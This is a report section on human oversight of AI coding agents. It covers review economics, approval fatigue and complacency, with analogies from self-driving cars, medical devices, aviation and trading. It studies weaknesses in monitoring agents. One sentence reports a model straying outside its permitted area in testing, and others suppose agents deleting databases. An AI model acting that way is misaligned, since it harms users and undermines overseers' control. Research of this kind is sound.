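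Suppose a review takes $2 of somebody's time, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $100. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, a review prevents an average of $4 in losses and is worth doing. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, a review prevents an average of $0.80 in losses, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even at an error rate of 2.5%, so a user who stops checking once the agent's error rate falls below that is responding correctly to a better tool.

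A small chance of disaster can make review worth its cost again. If one action in 100,000 would cause a $1 million loss, such as by deleting a company's records, reviewing for that risk alone saves an average of $8 per action. But the user would probably complete thousands of runs without seeing such a loss, just as a trial with a few partners can miss a model's rare failures.

The calculation also shows why one rule for all actions works badly. An agent that edits a file under version control, which keeps every earlier copy, can do little lasting damage, so *L* is small and the user can check the result later. An agent that emails a customer or deletes a database may do damage that the user can't undo. Irreversible calls made up only 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, but they would deserve far more than 0.8% of the user's attention, even if the agent made mistakes no more often on them than on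 other calls.

Reviewing plans is another good use of users' attention, because one decision settles many later actions. Users seem to recognise this. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

### Approval fatigue and complacency

The example assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors, but this share may fall as requests accumulate. People who must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, can become less attentive, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this term and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

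By August 2026 the company put the acceptance rate at 97%. This does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most are for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also accept. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

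The result has its own weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify removing the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at stake. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, in which case part of the decline reflects who they were and not how tired they had become. Real users could well do better. But they would have to do much better for review of every action to be worth its cost in the example above:

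| Probability of error | Loss if missed | Average saving if reviewers catch 80% | Average saving if reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $4.00 | $0.68 |
| 1% | $100 | $0.80 | $0.14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $8.00 | $1.36 |

At the lower catch rate, a $2 review loses money in every row. A reflexive click takes only a second and costs much less than $2, so it may still be worthwhile. But a firm may count that click as a careful review and rely on protection it does not have.

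Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) apply to coding agents another of her observations, that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get in catching the failures that remain, so they lose skill as well as attention. Research on complacency, the tendency to monitor dependable automation too little, has found that people watch such automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Coding agents encourage this divided attention, since much of their appeal is that programmers can do something else while the agent works.

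A better agent makes fewer errors, which is a good reason to review its work less. But the reviewer also gets less practice at spotting errors, and so is less likely to catch the next one. A user who looks only at the error rate will miss this drawback of reliability.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61%. Reading code and reviewing actions seem to be largely separate habits, perhaps because a person can study finished code as a list of changes but has to predict what an action will do before approving it. However, developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action unread, including destructive commands and changes to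 live systems.

Knowing about the risks of agents did not seem to make developers review their actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they do not claim that awareness causes carelessness. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without reading it can also be reasonable, and the researchers could not tell from the survey how many of these approvals were of that kind.

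### Why skipping review can be privately rational

So far, the person who decides on the review has also borne the loss. In a business, these are often different people. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this separation. The theory concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As this gap widens, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

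Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by these costs. If a task is cheap to automate and affordable to check, firms can safely hand it over to AI. If it is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, it falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone". Firms still face competitive pressure to automate these tasks. A firm that waits for proper checks pays more and delivers later than a rival that skips them, and the rival's customers may not notice the difference for years. The researchers think the cost of checking also explains which AI products spread first, since people can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds.

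A firm that uses unverified work keeps the savings, but other people bear part of the harm, a cost that economists call an externality. In the example with a $1 million disaster, a $2 review saved $8 on average. Suppose the firm would bear only a tenth of the loss and its customers the rest. The review then saves the firm only $0.80, so the firm rationally skips it, even though it would save everyone together $8. An outsider could not tell this decision from skipping a review that nobody needs. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such losses, so that firms count the full harm when they decide whether to review.

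The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that something similar happens on a small scale. Half of the developers agreed they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to approve such code. But 46% worried about being held responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. These developers do not expect others to bear all the consequences, which weakens their incentive to skip the review.

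The theory depends most on its claim that verification must stay expensive. This is only partly true in software, where one run of automated tests can check thousands of lines and version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. Catalini and colleagues call for investment in tools that make agents' behaviour easier to observe. They are more doubtful about having AI check AI, since systems with similar blind spots may miss the same errors and make people more confident in the results. If checking tools improve as fast as agents do, the gap need not widen. The theory identifies the incentive, but it does not establish how much unverified work firms already rely on.

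### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic is more hopeful about its users' habits. It argues that good oversight requires a person to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument about approvals. It is harder to establish whether experienced users are ready to intervene at the right moment.

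Knowledge of the task seems to help people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A classifier rated each user's expertise from the conversation. In sessions rated expert, one prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. When sessions ran into errors or failed tests, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in a success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'.

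This supports the idea that a person can give an agent more autonomy and still supervise it well. But expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert on a bookkeeping script. Someone with 750 sessions may know the tool thoroughly but have little knowledge of the subject. The results on expertise therefore cannot show that long use makes people better supervisors.

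The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous because users interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's February data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Among developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions keep the work on course. This is valuable supervision, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of how often people stop something dangerous.

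Counting interruptions also misses most of the corrections people make. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, usually by pointing out a mistake or reporting a failure in their next message. These developers evidently often check work after it is done, though they chose to have their sessions logged and may be more careful than most. Over eight months, however, the agent went from writing virtually all of the code users kept in under 20% of sessions to doing so in over 50%. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. Users also kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions, which could mean that it was better or that they checked it less.

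Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found no sign that those who give agents more autonomy use more safeguards or review risky actions more closely. Both would be expected to increase if experienced users replaced approvals with something stronger. The survey compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in each of 11 development activities with how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions this way more often. More autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of a safeguard in any of 110 comparisons. The survey relies on self-reports, and 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, which may make up for some of the approvals given without close review. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.

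The hopeful reading is thus most convincing for errors that are frequent, visible and easy to undo. Experienced users see many of these and have learned where agents tend to make mistakes. There is much less evidence for it when it comes to rare destructive actions, where review is most valuable according to the calculation. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it, and a correction in the next message would come too late.

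Developers seem to want changes that would close this gap. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers called for more reliable work, and 59% called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible mistakes. Limits and reversibility reduce the loss from errors, and visible actions make errors easier to catch. A product could also request approval only for the few actions that can do serious harm, so that people see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

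Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but many other workers have no such test. A lawyer who receives a contract from an agent may need nearly as long to check it as to write it. Anthropic expects that in such fields the move from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower or take a different form.

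## What self-driving cars, medical devices, aircraft and automated trading show

Coding agents are only a few years old, and many of the figures on how people supervise them come from a company that sells them. Self-driving cars, medical devices, aircraft and automated trading have longer histories of moving from close to looser supervision. Developers of self-driving cars, medical devices and aircraft had to satisfy a regulator before people could stop checking the machine's decisions, whereas regulators imposed many of the safeguards on automated trading only after accidents.

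### Permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for self-driving cars in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who can take over. It then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and after that it can apply to deploy them commercially. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules, which require a company to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can later restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company drives, and how many cars it runs.

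On 23 October, 26 companies had permission to test self-driving cars with a safety driver in California (California DMV, 2026). Permit holders drove more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone furthest with driverless taxis in the United States. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and part of Austin in 2024. It now runs more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California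 in September, though Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there. Waymo may soon grow much faster. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) repeats a report from unnamed sources that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

### The 3/*n* rule

A company that wants to remove a safety driver has to argue from the trips its cars have already made. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate the tester cannot rule out satisfies

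(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

An agent that has completed 1,000 actions without a failure may still fail up to 0.3% of the time. If one of the actions fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions, and the tester needs nearly 1,600 actions in total to bring it back to 0.3%.

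In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only a few million miles without one. But self-driving cars will sometimes kill someone, and estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish that a car is safe before its release.

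| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agent actions | 3 per 1,000 actions | None agreed |
| 50,000 miles, California's minimum per testing phase for cars | 60 per million miles | About 4 crashes per million miles |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |

California's minimum mileage is a weak test by itself. A car could complete it without a crash even if its underlying crash rate were 15 times that of a human driver. The safety case has to supply most of the evidence, and the DMV has to rely on its power to restrict a fleet later to address problems the safety case misses.

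Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it do not change.

### Waymo's crash record

In its first million miles without a driver, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would report to the police. That is too few to show whether its cars were safer than human drivers, because two collisions in a million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per million, a range that includes the human rate.

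The best independent evidence came three years later from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS first had to make the records comparable, because self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. It judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of 736 crashes across all the companies. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the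 sample was small.

Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles in five urban areas up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure implies about three such crashes, against 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The comparison leaves out motorways and, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, includes almost no driving in snow and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also chose the method, though it builds on an earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis.

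Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars, so the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. This matters to someone asking whether the software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, but less to a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, because the taxis replace the cars people actually drive. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that safety totals can be used as publicity and to play down traffic jams, minor incidents and odd cases. Waymo cannot rebut this with its injury figures, which do not measure those things.

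Waymo now has strong evidence on injuries but not on deaths. Clubic notes that the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles in the 17 years since the project began. Over that distance, human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the national rate Kalra and Paddock used. Their test requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo would fall just short even if there had been none.

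### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission gave robotaxis full access to San Francisco, although the city had asked for safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission shares authority over the cars with the state's DMV. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was one of the companies that benefited.

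On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road, which may have made her injuries worse. Cruise met the California DMV the next day and did not disclose this second movement. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that the DMV cited both safety and the details Cruise had left out.

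The DMV left Cruise one permit, for testing with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. This in effect moved the company back to the first stage. Stages make this kind of partial reversal possible, but the regulator has to know what happened, and here it depended on Cruise to tell it. The regulator could not have identified a poor safety record from the federal data either. IIHS found 50 crashes by Cruise cars that a person would probably have reported, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish the miles its cars had driven. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

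### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor having to interpret the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

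The FDA based its decision to let clinics use the software alone on a trial in which specialists checked its answers. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained usable results for 819. The software caught 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild diabetic retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

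A few hundred patients were enough because the trial measured common events and did not have to show that the system almost never fails. The system misses 13% of cases, but the disease usually progresses slowly, clinics repeat the test, and many patients would otherwise get no eye examination. In a trial with 164 young people, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that all of those offered the AI examination completed one within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way.

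Few other systems have followed. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, but nearly all help a clinician, for example by marking a suspicious area on a scan. The few that reach a diagnosis without a clinician mostly screen for the same eye disease.

IDx-DR was not widely used after it was permitted, partly because clinics had no standard way to charge for the test. American doctors bill insurers with a code for each procedure, and a code for automated retinal diagnosis took effect only in 2021. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, set a national price the following year. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, by Kevin Wu and colleagues, covers 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI, for coronary artery disease and for diabetic retinopathy, had more than 10,000 claims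 each. By comparison, tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have regular eye exams. For years, IDx-DR was allowed to make its one decision on its own, but few patients were tested with it.

### Autopilots and the second pilot

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in Paris in 1914, flying past the crowd with his hands off the controls. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965. By 2015, Boeing 777 pilots in a survey reported flying by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight, and Airbus pilots for about half that time.

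Airlines reduced cockpit crews much more slowly than automation took over the flying. A long-haul aircraft of the 1940s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better instruments and radios made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The need for a flight engineer was disputed until 1981, when a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners. Two pilots have been the minimum on large passenger aircraft ever since.

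Regulators require airliners to be far more reliable than flight records alone could demonstrate. Under American and European certification standards, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate. It would take 1,000 aircraft in constant flight more than 340 years to complete those hours. Engineers therefore base their case for safety on the aircraft's design. They duplicate critical parts, analyse how each can fail, and follow strict procedures for writing and testing software. This works when they understand the system well enough to explain how its parts produce its behaviour.

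The method can fail when a system is given more authority after the safety analysis is done. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for regulators put the most the software could move the tail at 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without updating the document. Faulty sensor readings activated the software in two crashes that killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

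Manufacturers have proposed a further reduction, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Pilots' unions oppose it. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research that could not establish that this would be as safe in current cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included the risk that the pilot flying alone could become ill or drowsy unnoticed, the time the resting pilot would need to become fully alert, and the loss of a colleague to check decisions. EASA chose to look first at whether more advanced cockpits could make two-pilot flights safer. In the United States, federal rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights.

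The second pilot is there for rare emergencies as well as ordinary flying, so a rising share of automated flying is weak evidence that the second pilot can be removed. Similarly, an office agent's ability to handle 95% of cases is weak evidence that it can work unsupervised if the remaining 5% include the dangerous ones. This history does not show, however, that every machine needs two people overseeing it.

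### Automated trading and circuit breakers

Algorithms came to dominate American share trading in about a decade. In 2001, American exchanges began to quote prices in cents instead of fractions, which made very small, very fast trades more attractive, and electronic markets competed for the business. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at half of share volume or more. No one required each algorithm to pass a public test before it traded. Firms had good reason to test their own software, and did, but other people could also lose money when it failed.

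On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company used an algorithm to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and its counterpart for futures markets, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9%. A five-second pause in the futures market stopped the fall there, and prices recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that day, so the fund's algorithm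 was probably not the only cause.

Regulators responded within weeks. Exchanges began to pause trading in a single share when its price moved 10% in five minutes, and in November the SEC adopted a rule that made brokers check orders automatically before sending them to a market. That rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update accidentally reactivated it. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders into the market. The SEC later found that the firm's controls had not complied with the rule. Knight survived only with emergency funding and merged with a competitor the next year.

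In 2013 exchanges replaced the first trading pauses with price bands, which block trades at prices too far from a share's recent price. They also revised the older circuit breakers, which halt the whole market after a steep fall. These worked as designed four times in March 2020. But pauses can also disrupt trading, as on 24 August 2015, when almost 1,300 pauses in single securities made it harder for traders to price the funds that held those securities.

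Circuit breakers work even when no one knows why an algorithm failed. But they rely on all orders passing through exchanges that can stop them and later cancel bad trades. An AI agent may send an email, change a database and buy something from three different companies, with no single point where it can be stopped.

### Where the comparisons fail for general AI models

A self-driving taxi is designed for a fixed operating domain, meaning particular roads, speeds and weather. IDx-DR works with photographs from one kind of camera, and an autopilot hands control back to the pilot outside set limits. But users can give a general AI model tasks as different as a contract and a chemistry question, including tasks its developer never tested. A clean record on contracts is weak evidence that the model will handle chemistry questions well.

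Developers also replace their models within months, which breaks the assumption Strigini pointed out. Waymo's software and cars changed during its 271 million miles too, but the task remained driving, and the company could add one city at a time. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, and the newer model strayed outside its permitted area far less often in testing. Though an improvement, the change shows that one version can be a poor guide to the next. The FDA can partly address this problem for medical software by approving a plan that specifies future changes and the tests the maker must run on each. This approach suits a system with one task and a known measure of success, but would be much harder to apply to a model whose next version may do things the plan doesn't list.

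AI agents have no good equivalent of the mile driven. Companies count actions, sessions, tasks or hours, but none of these measures how much could have gone wrong. In Anthropic's February sample, 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. At that share, 1,000 actions without a failure would include only about eight irreversible ones. Eight trials without a failure still leave open a failure rate of up to 31% on the actions where a failure would do the most harm. A firm should therefore count each kind of action separately before it widens an agent's authority.

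AI developers need not wait years to collect enough data, as Waymo did, because a popular agent can complete millions of actions in very little time. But an agent's failures are harder to recognise than a car crash. A wrong clause in a contract, for example, may go unnoticed until someone sues.

General models also enter many industries at once. When California suspended Cruise's permits, people in San Francisco could take another taxi, and hospitals and banks were unaffected. A flaw in a widely used general model could affect taxis, hospitals and banks on the same day, and each would have a different regulator. Automated trading is the closest parallel of the four cases, because separate firms' systems reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

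### Promoting an employee

AI agents are also often compared to new employees. A manager checks a junior accountant's work closely, sees few mistakes, and gradually allows larger payments without a second signature. This comparison offers sound advice on where to begin with an agent, which is to grant small permissions, check its early work and raise its spending limit with experience.

A manager who promotes someone relies on much more than that person's record. Someone who has processed two hundred invoices correctly could still have an error rate of up to 1.5%, so the record alone would be poor evidence. But the manager also knows a great deal about people in general. Someone who handles difficult invoices well can usually handle easy ones, will probably notice a request that makes no sense, and does not want to lose the job or be prosecuted. These expectations can fail for an AI model,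 which may draft an excellent contract and then make an error that no trainee would. A manager therefore has less background knowledge to rely on when judging a model, and should ask for more statistical evidence.

The accountant is also the same person after the promotion, whereas a developer can replace an AI model with a new version. The new version takes over the old one's name, permissions and work at the firm, but the track record comes from the old version. Rerunning the old version's tasks on the new one helps, particularly the tasks that once caused trouble, but it cannot reveal faults that only the new version has.

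Running thousands of copies of one model creates a different problem, because they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 accountants each process one invoice a day, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake. The firm will see about ten mistakes a day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that appears one day in a hundred, perhaps when a supplier changes its invoice format. On 99 days there are no mistakes, and on the remaining day there are 1,000. The average is still ten a day, but the firm may no longer have the staff to correct 1,000 invoices at once.

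The shared flaw also makes the 3/*n* rule unreliable, because 50,000 invoices handled by the copies over 50 days are closer to 50 independent trials than to 50,000. After those 50 days, the firm has about a 60% chance of having seen no errors. If it saw none and treated the invoices as independent trials, it would conclude that the error rate is below 0.006%, when the true average is 1%.

Real copies fall between these extremes, since they receive different inputs and do not always respond identically. A developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every copy at once, whereas an employer has to retrain each accountant. Until the flaw is fixed, a firm can limit the damage by capping how many payments its agents may make in an hour, much as an exchange pauses trading in a falling share.

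## From helping with single tasks to reorganised work

A firm that trusts an AI system with a task may still leave the task to a person, because fitting the system to the firm's own work can cost more than the system saves. When AI speeds up one task, the results may sit longer before someone handles the next one. Firms can reduce this delay by rearranging work around the system, but most of the evidence on the effects of doing so comes from software development.

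### The cost of fitting AI to a workplace

Bakers inspect their ingredients by eye, and a computer vision system (software that interprets images) could do this for them. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises research on the economics of such systems, uses a small bakery to explain why it usually does not. Inspection takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so in a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, it accounts for about $14,000 in wages, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread the cost over many more bakers. If the system cost $100,000 a year, for example, a bakery would need about 35 bakers to break even. The researchers call this break-even size the "minimum viable scale".

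They made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks in the American economy, and surveyed workers to find out how accurate a system would have to be. About 80% of the tasks were technically feasible to automate. But only 23%, measured by the pay for them, were also cheaper to automate than to leave to people. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If suppliers sold each system across a whole industry at competitive prices, the share worth automating could reach 88%.

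These estimates use 2022 wages and concern systems trained for a particular visual task. They predate the general models that can now interpret a photograph on request, so the 23% is a poor guide to what firms could automate today. But firms still have to do some work to adapt a general model. An accounting firm that subscribes to one has to connect it to client records, decide what it may change and test it on the firm's own cases.

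Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allowed for firms automating part of a task rather than all or none of it. Each further gain in a model's accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, so a firm may do best to stop at a moderately accurate system and have people do the rest. Suppose an industrial bakery spends $100,000 a year on inspection. A system that handles 80% of the work costs $50,000 a year and saves $80,000, for a net gain of $30,000. A system that handles 99% costs $120,000 and saves $99,000, for a net loss of $21,000. The bakery should buy the cheaper system and keep some of its inspectors.

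If ten bakeries share the cost, each gains a net $75,000 with the cheaper system and $87,000 with the more accurate one, so they should choose the second. Sharing the cost lets firms adopt systems they could not afford alone, and it makes automating more of each task worthwhile.

Li and colleagues estimate that a firm developing its own systems would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. This estimate comes from a different model than the 23% figure, so the lower number does not show a decline. They find that the share rises sharply when one service supplies the whole economy. They calibrated their model only on computer vision but expect similar results for language models, whose accuracy also improves with diminishing returns. The benefit of sharing a service also depends on how alike the customers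 are. If every bakery has different lighting and ingredients, each has to pay again for some of the work of adapting the system.

### Chains of steps

So far this report has treated each task separately, but most work is a sequence of steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how firms divide such a sequence between people and AI. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also pass its result straight to another AI step without a check. The researchers call a run of AI steps with one human check at the end a "chain". For example, a data scientist might define a question, fetch data, analyse it, draft a report and present the findings. AI could do the middle three steps, with the data scientist checking only the report.

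Let *t* be the time a person needs to request and check one attempt at the chain, and let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the chances that AI completes each of the *n* steps. If the person repeats the attempt until every step succeeds, the expected time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Adding a step to the chain makes failure somewhat more likely but requires no extra check, so it can make sense to give AI a step that a person could do faster by hand. Suppose the data scientist can fetch the data in 10 minutes, while requesting and checking an AI attempt takes 15. Checking the report takes 20 minutes, and AI succeeds at each of the two steps 95% of the time. If the data scientist fetches the data and AI drafts the report, the expected total is about 31 minutes (10 + 20/0.95). If AI does both and the data scientist checks only the report, the expected total is about 22 minutes (20/0.95²).

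The order of steps also affects how much time AI saves. In one of the researchers' examples, each step takes five units of time to do by hand and one unit to check. AI always succeeds at half the steps and succeeds at the other half only 10% of the time. Doing ten steps by hand takes 50 units. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best division of work between the person and AI takes 30 units, because the person has to check each easy step separately. If the easy steps come first, AI can do all five in a chain that needs only one check, and the total falls to 26. Two jobs can therefore have the same number of tasks that AI does well but benefit from it to different degrees. A lecturer, for instance, can hand over a block of preparation, while a tutor alternates between preparing and responding to a student.

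Demirer, Horton and colleagues looked for these patterns in American occupations, using Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with Claude. Steps done by AI tended to be next to one another. In occupations where the suitable steps were more scattered, people used AI for a smaller share of steps. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. These results fit the model. However, the researchers had GPT generate the order of steps in each occupation, and they did not observe any firm rearranging its work.

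Rearranging work can also change who does which job. When one employee passes work to another, the first has to explain it, and the time this takes is a hand-off cost in the model. Combining the jobs avoids that cost, but the firm then needs someone with all the necessary skills and pays their higher wage even for simple work. In another of the researchers' examples, two specialists together cost 26 units and one generalist costs 36. AI then makes both steps less demanding, while the hand-off takes as long as before. Two specialists now cost 18 units and one generalist costs 16, so the firm merges the jobs and saves 2 units more than it would by only speeding up each specialist.

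### Why a small gain in quality can move many steps at once

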